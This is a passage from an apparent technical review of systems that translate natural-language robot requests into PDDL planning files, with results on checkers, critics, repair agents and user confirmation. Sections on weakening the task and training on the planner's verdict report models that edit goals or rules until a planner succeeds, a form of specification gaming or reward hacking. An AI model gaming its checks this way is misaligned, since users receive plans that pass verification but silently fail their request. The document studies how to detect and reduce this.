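A motion planner can help with some of these cases because it works with coordinates. Siburian, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning*, connected ViLaIn to a motion planner for a robot with two arms. After the PDDL planner finds a plan, the motion planner looks for movements that avoid collisions. If it finds none, GPT-4o receives a report of what went wrong and revises the problem file, for example by adding that one arm can't reach the knife in its holder:

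`(CanNotReach a_bot knife knife_holder)`

With up to three such corrections, average success on five kinds of cooking task rose from 45% to about 77%. But the motion planner can't correct the detector's labelling errors. The detector sometimes labelled an apple as a tomato, and a path to the object may be free of collisions whichever fruit it is.

### Checking the facts again during execution

The initial state can also become out of date, for instance if the robot drops a cup. Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025), in *ViPlan*, tested a method that keeps checking:

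1. A vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about each possible fact, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?" The answers form the initial state, and a planner makes a plan.
2. Before each action, the model answers the questions for that action's preconditions.
3. After the action, it answers the questions for the effects.
4. If any answer differs from what the plan requires, the system judges all the facts again and makes a new plan.

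The researchers compared this with having the same models choose actions directly from the images. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over five open models and several versions of each method.

| Domain | Judging facts for a planner | Choosing actions directly |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 46 | 9 |
| Household | 5 | 34 |

In Blocksworld, the stronger models judged `on` and the left and right relations almost perfectly, though `clear` was harder. In the household tasks, even the strongest model was right less than 90% of the time about whether an object was open, reachable or next to another. An attempt at one task can take up to 120 judgements, and a single error can make it fail. GPT-5.2 did better with the planner in Blocksworld but better without it in the household tasks.

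The higher household score for direct planning doesn't mean that those models understood the images better. When the researchers gave one model blank images, its direct planning still solved 24% of the household tasks, the same as with real images, but its success in Blocksworld fell from 16% to 4%. The model could apparently guess suitable actions for a familiar kitchen task from the text alone.

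According to Merler and colleagues, an earlier study reported that DKPROMPT, a similar checking method, did much better than direct planning on five household tasks. But in that study only DKPROMPT could revise its plan along the way, whereas in ViPlan both methods could.

Checking works best when the second look provides new information. If a grasp fails and the hand is plainly empty, asking "Is the agent holding a bowl?" reveals the problem, and the system can try again. But if the model misreads the same scene in the same way twice, the check confirms the wrong reading.

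The checks can also introduce errors. Suppose a plan has ten actions with six questions each, and the model answers each question correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. Even if the plan runs correctly, the chance of no false alarms across all 60 questions is about 5%. Each false alarm makes the system judge the whole scene again, when it may record something false.

Merler and colleagues found that a wrong "no" about a precondition can leave the planner unable to find a plan, while a wrong "yes" leads the robot to attempt an impossible action, often repeatedly. Adding a record of the failed attempt to the prompt barely helped. Their simulator rejected impossible actions without changing anything, but a physical robot attempting one might knock something over.

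The questions also cover only the facts that the current action mentions, so they don't test whether the goal is what the user wanted or whether `cup1` is the blue cup. The household tests avoided some of these difficulties because the simulator supplied the facts that were out of view and the researchers labelled identical objects in the images.

Evidence from a source other than the camera is more useful for catching a consistent misreading. UniPlan, for example, takes the state of the robot's hands from the robot's own systems and forbids the vision-language model from writing facts about the robot. A gripper that has closed completely is empty, even if the image suggests otherwise. No equally simple sensor can detect whether a cup is on a tray.

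A robot may also get accurate facts too late. Siburian and colleagues' robot updates its information after slicing food and replans its next movements if necessary. In the most common failure on the physical robot, slicing pushed the food into a position where the robot could no longer pick it up.

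## Checking and repairing a translation without an answer key

Planetarium can detect a file that describes the wrong task by comparing it with a correct one. A robot in someone's kitchen has only the user's request and whatever programs can derive from it. Rosa, Santos and colleagues designed the system in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* for this situation. They used reference files only afterwards, to measure how often the system's own checks were right.

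### Five checks

A language model receives the user's description and an expert's domain file, and writes a problem file. The file then goes through five checks:

| Check | What it compares | Can find | Can't find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | the file with PDDL's grammar | a missing parenthesis | a well-formed falsehood |
| Domain check | the file with the domain file's declarations | `(hand-empty)` where the domain has `arm-empty` | a missing or false fact |
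| Planner | the goal with what the actions can achieve | a missing `(clear C)` that leaves no plan | a missing goal fact |
| Validator (VAL) | the plan with the files that produced it | a mistake by the planner | a mistake in the files |
| Critic | the file with the user's description | any of these, in principle | whatever the critic misreads |

The validator, VAL, adds little here. In every setting Rosa and colleagues report, the share of files with a valid plan equals the share with any plan, so VAL rejected none of the planner's plans.

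Only the critic, a language model with its own prompt, compares the file with what the user wrote. It is instructed to cite specific evidence for each objection, and to accept a file that passes the other checks unless it finds a concrete contradiction or omission. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1-mini was both the writer and the critic.

The system accepts a file only if it passes all five checks. Otherwise it sends the model its draft, a list of the problems, and an instruction to fix them with the smallest set of edits. The model gets two chances to repair the file, and the process stops early if the model returns the file unchanged.

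### Accepted files and matching files

Each row of the table covers about 60 tasks and shows results after repair, with one worked example in the prompt. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of files that the system accepted, and the second is the percentage that matched the reference. In the first two rows, a file matches if it passes Planetarium's equivalence test. The other domains have no such test, so a file matches if it contains the same facts as the reference after the objects are renamed. AutoPlanBench is another benchmark with template-generated descriptions.

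| Tasks | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | 58 / 42 | 98 / 98 | 100 / 100 |
| The same three domains in AutoPlanBench | 75 / 71 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Depot, Logistics and Satellite | 48 / 65 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 67 |
| Tasks with time or numbers | 73 / 7 | 97 / 13 | 100 / 22 |

On Planetarium, the system accepted 35 of GPT-4.1-mini's 60 files, but 12 of those described a different task. It also rejected 2 correct files. The newer models did far better, but acceptance still did not guarantee a correct file. Without a worked example, all 59 of GPT-5.5's completed files passed every check, but 4 were not equivalent to the reference.

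The wording of the descriptions mattered as much as the domain. When GPT-4.1-mini had no example to follow, the system accepted none of its files for Planetarium's Gripper tasks but 84% of its files for AutoPlanBench's Gripper tasks.

### Time and numbers

The tasks in the last row use PDDL 2.1, the version that added numbers and durations. They come from three competition domains about moving crates, driving trucks and exploring with rovers. Their problem files may also need starting values, such as a rover's energy, and a line specifying what the plan should minimise or maximise.

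The system accepted 44 of GPT-4.1-mini's 60 files for these tasks, and 40 of the 44 didn't match the reference. Some of those 40 may be correct, because the fact-for-fact comparison also rejects correct files. On Planetarium, it rejected 14 correct files from Opus 4.7.

Some of the 40 may be real errors, though, and at least one accepted file in these domains was. A request asked a rover to collect a soil sample, report the result and recharge as few times as possible. The model's file had the right goal but left out this line:

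`(:metric minimize (recharges))`

Without it, the planner can return a plan with any number of recharges. The omission can't make the search fail or the plan invalid, so only the critic could have caught it, but the critic accepted the file.

In Depot, Logistics and Satellite, GPT-5.5's mismatches nearly disappeared once it had a worked example whose conventions it could copy. On tasks with time or numbers, an example raised its rate of matching files only from 7% to 13%, and Opus 4.7's rate fell from 25% to 22%. Either the conventions in those files are hard to learn from one example, or more of the mismatches are real errors. Rosa and colleagues suggest testing whether plans made for one file also work in the other, which would help show which explanation is right.

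The format may be part of the difficulty. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) had models describe tasks with timed steps that can overlap, as in cooking. In PDDL 2.1, errors multiplied as the tasks grew, because each step needs its own predicates, effects and goal facts. Errors stayed rare when the models wrote for CP-SAT, a solver that takes the schedule's structure directly, and most were single wrong durations.

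### Repairing files that were right

Repair helped GPT-4.1-mini on Planetarium. Without an example, the number of accepted files rose from 20 to 30, and the number of equivalent ones from 11 to 16. But in Depot, Logistics and Satellite, the number that matched the reference fell from 40 to 34, while the number accepted rose by one. With an example, matches fell from 43 to 39 and acceptances didn't change.

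The critic is the likely cause. On the first attempt without an example, 40 files matched the reference but the system accepted only 24 files in total, so it sent at least 16 matching files back for repair.

For example, one rejected Depot file stated that a crate was clear and also on top of another crate. The critic called this a contradiction, but in this domain "clear" means only that nothing is on top of the crate. If the model had responded by deleting the fact that the crate was clear, the hoist could not have lifted it, and the correct file would have become unsolvable.

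Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of the critic's verdicts by hand, judging each file by the user's description and not by the reference:

| | File faithful to the description | File not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepted | 9 | 3 |
| Critic rejected | 8 | 4 |

The critic was right in 13 of 24 cases (54%), about the same as the 55% that Hu and colleagues found when a model looked for semantic errors in domain files. Of the 12 files the critic accepted, 75% were faithful, compared with 71% of all 24, so in this sample its approval was almost no evidence that a file was faithful. The sample is small and deliberately mixed different kinds of output, so it can't give a reliable general rate.

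The critic did better on Planetarium. With an example in the prompt, the planner found plans for 50 of GPT-4.1-mini's files, of which at least 25 described the wrong task. The system accepted 12 of these wrong files, so it stopped at least 13, probably mostly because of the critic. A critic that catches half of the silent failures is useful if it rarely rejects good files, as on Planetarium. In Depot, Logistics and Satellite, it rejected good files often enough to be harmful.

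The audit covered only GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 accepted nearly everything they had written. This was justified on Planetarium, but it is unknown whether it was justified on the tasks with time or numbers.

### An agent that chooses its own checks

PDDLCoder, the system that Laule and colleagues published in August 2026, also writes the domain file, so it has no trusted rules to check against. It works as an agent: the model decides at each step which tool to use next, for up to 50 steps. It has four kinds of tool:

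- **Editing.** The model can create, read and change PDDL files. The system refuses any change that would introduce a syntax error.
- **Syntax checks.** VAL reports errors with line numbers, and Fast Downward applies a stricter check.
- **Planning.** Fast Downward searches for up to a minute. If the task has no solution, the model receives details such as which actions can never happen.
- **Plan review.** A second prompt to the same model asks whether the plan makes physical and logical sense.

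The reviewer gets the English description, the plan and the names of the actions, but not the PDDL files. Laule and colleagues withhold the files so that the reviewer concentrates on what the robot would do rather than how the model wrote it down. Rosa and colleagues' critic does read the PDDL file.

The test used 106 problems from the NL-pddlgym benchmark, in four domains: Hanoi, Elevator, Satellite and the ring-sorting task described earlier. Their plans have between 2 and 557 steps. A simulator runs each plan under rules hidden from the agent. Since the agent invents its own action parameters, another model first translates the plan into the simulator's terms. That model correctly translated 98.1% of the plans from the reference files.

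The table shows what happened with DeepSeek v4 Flash when the researchers removed parts of the system.

| Version | Syntax error | No plan | Wrong plan | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| Reviewer sees the plan before translation | 7 | 1 | 11 | 87 |
| No plan review | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| Editing tools only | 12 | 7 | 19 | 68 |
| Same tools in a fixed order | 19 | 2 | 25 | 60 |

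Plan review made the largest difference of any single tool, cutting wrong plans from 28 to 9, but it also more than doubled the output the model had to write. Letting the model choose the order of steps helped too, perhaps because it could then correct one line at a time, while the version with a set order rewrote whole files and allowed only five rounds of each kind of correction.

Adding a parser and a planner to the editing tools, without plan review, reduced visible failures from 19 to 5. But the system solved only 5 more tasks, and the number of wrong plans rose from 19 to 28. Each version ran only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

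The reviewer's quality also depends on the model. With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model, PDDLCoder solved 65 tasks and returned 31 wrong plans, often because the reviewer missed the fault. With Llama 4 Scout, it solved none, and nearly every run ended in a syntax error.

### A repair that changes the rules

In one of PDDLCoder's successful runs, a repair satisfied every check but still departed from the description. A robot had to sort four coloured rings onto five coloured pegs. In the first plan, it placed the yellow ring on the yellow peg and then took the green ring from underneath it. The reviewer pointed out that the robot would pick up the yellow ring again.

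The natural repair is to record which ring is on top. The agent instead made `(peg_empty ?p)` a precondition for placing a ring, so each peg can hold only one ring.

The description contains no such limit, and Laule and colleagues acknowledge that other repairs were possible. The new plan worked in the simulator because one peg was free. If five rings occupied all five pegs, each on the wrong one, the robot could sort them by temporarily stacking one ring on another. Under the new rule, it could only put each ring back where it found it, so a planner using the same domain file would find no plan for that task.

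This rule was too strict, so the error would at least be visible, but a repair that makes the task too easy is harder to notice.

### Succeeding by weakening the task

Take the earlier request to put a blue cup on a tray, and suppose the translator left out `(clear tray1)`. The planner finds no plan. Any of these changes would produce one:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Add `(clear tray1)` to the initial state | correct, if the tray really is empty |
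| Change the goal to `(on cup1 table1)` | already true, so the plan has no steps |
| Remove the rule that the tray must be clear | the robot may put the cup down on top of a bowl |

The planner treats all three as successes. A system that revises its files until the planner finds a plan therefore has no basis for choosing the first over the others, unless another part of the process refers back to the request or the scene.

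Current systems handle this differently. *BiPOP* (2026), which plans for a robot with two arms, sends a "no plan" result back to the language model and prompts it to revise the initial state or the goal. *LAPI(S)2* (Musumeci, Drid and colleagues, 2026) locks the initial state during repairs so that the model can't replace it with an easier one, but this would also block the correct repair in the cup example. In their repair prompt, Rosa and colleagues instruct the model to follow the user's description whenever the feedback conflicts with it.

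Musumeci and colleagues also measured how far a system's own checks can be trusted. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the seven LLM+P domains and had it write the domain files as well. Every final plan passed validation against the generated files, but only 73% ran in a simulator with the correct rules, even though the system had received feedback from that simulator. The rate was 90% in Blocksworld and 35% in Storage.

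### Training on the planner's verdict

A model would probably weaken the task more often if the planner's result were also its reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, and training makes those that earn a reward more likely. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that wrote both PDDL files for tasks in four domains.

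They call a file faithful if the planner solves it and it also keeps the original goal, objects and rules, which they check against a reference after training. Drift is the share of solved files that are not faithful:

drift = (solved − faithful) / solved

| Method | Solved (%) | Faithful (%) | Drift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained, up to six drafts | 34.8 | 27.1 | 22.1 |
| Qwen, untrained, up to five revisions | 49.8 | 37.5 | 24.7 |
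| GPT-4o, untrained, up to five revisions | 54.3 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Qwen, trained on the planner's verdict only | 39.8 | 25.6 | 35.7 |
| Qwen, trained in three roles | 70.8 | 66.3 | 6.4 |

The model trained only on whether the planner solved its files produced more solved files than the untrained model, but fewer faithful ones. The most common fault was a weakened goal, which accounted for 38.4% of the drift. Multiplying this share by the drift rate among solved files gives about 14% of solved files with a weakened goal.

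Revision without training was less harmful. It raised the share of faithful files from 27.1% to 37.5% and increased drift only slightly. But because more files were solved, the share of all tasks that ended in silent failure also rose, from about 8% to 12%.

The paper's method trains one model in three roles. An Actor writes the files, a Judge predicts whether the planner will solve them, and an Editor repairs the failures. The Actor's reward includes both the Judge's score and the planner's result. Drift fell to 6.4%, and weakened goals fell to about 1% of the solved files.

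It isn't clear why this works. The Judge learns only from the planner's verdicts, so a perfect Judge would give every solved file the top score, faithful or not. In the experiments, faithful files averaged 0.76 and unfaithful solved files averaged 0.48. The Judge separates the two only because it hasn't fully learned its target, so more training could remove the difference. Zhang, Mao and colleagues argue that sharing parameters among the roles leaves less room for shortcuts, but their proof depends on strong assumptions about how training changes the model. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. For Blocksworld with disguised names, one table shows 13% faithful files without the Judge, while another shows no solved files with only the Actor and Editor.

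The underlying problem also occurs outside PDDL. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models more likely to exploit flaws in how a task is scored. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write specifications that a program must satisfy. An empty specification is easy to verify and could receive a higher reward than a meaningful one that fails, so SpecRL gives empty specifications no reward. A PDDL system could also give no reward for goals that are already true at the start, but this wouldn't catch a goal that omits one of five required facts.

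### Showing the translation to the user

The user knows what the request meant, so a system could describe the file to the user in plain language and ask for confirmation. Rosa and colleagues list this as future work, and the survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* also calls for explanations that let people correct generated files. This approach depends on people noticing errors.

The most direct evidence comes from *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), a temporal logic study in which 62 people judged specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. A specification was valid only if every plan that satisfied it would win the game. Participants could answer that it was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed plans that lose.

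Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who approved every one would have scored about 50%. Participants did well on the valid specifications but were usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. The same kind of error, where a specification permits something it should forbid, causes silent failures in PDDL. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better. Confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers.

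Siu and colleagues found no significant difference in people's accuracy whether specifications appeared as formulas, indented English or decision trees. They also reviewed 25 papers that described formal specifications as easy for people to interpret, and none had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

Problem files in basic PDDL may be easier to check, because they are lists of simple facts with no nested conditions about time. A user who reads "the blue cup is on the table" can check by looking at the table. But the user still has to notice what is missing. In the rover example, an English version of the file would give the correct goal but not mention recharging. A program could make the gap easier to see by printing a line for every part of the file, including "Minimise: nothing".

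Another option is to simulate the plan and show the user the result. This works well when the translation has weakened the goal, since a user who asked for a reversed stack will see a block left on the table. It works less well when the translation omits a rule, because the user can notice the omission only if the plan happens to break that rule. If the translation omits an instruction to minimise something, the simulation won't help unless the user can think of a better plan.

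Studies of related systems suggest that people can give useful corrections this way. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system a shared physical activity, and the system then demonstrated what it had learned. Most participants gave a single round of feedback. Feedback made the learned programs about 17% more complete on average, and 18 of the 20 participants found the corrections easy to make. In *CEDAR* (2026), a person teaches rules for Minecraft by supplying examples that the current version gets wrong. A rule about sleeping at night took eight examples. The only person tested was one of the researchers, and a wrong answer would have taught the system a wrong rule.

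None of these studies measured how often users catch errors in a PDDL file. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) showed people a PDDL planner's output in plain language, but measured their trust in the planner. Siu and colleagues' participants were about as confident when approving a bad specification as when approving a good one. If that result carries over to PDDL, trust is a poor guide to whether a file is correct.
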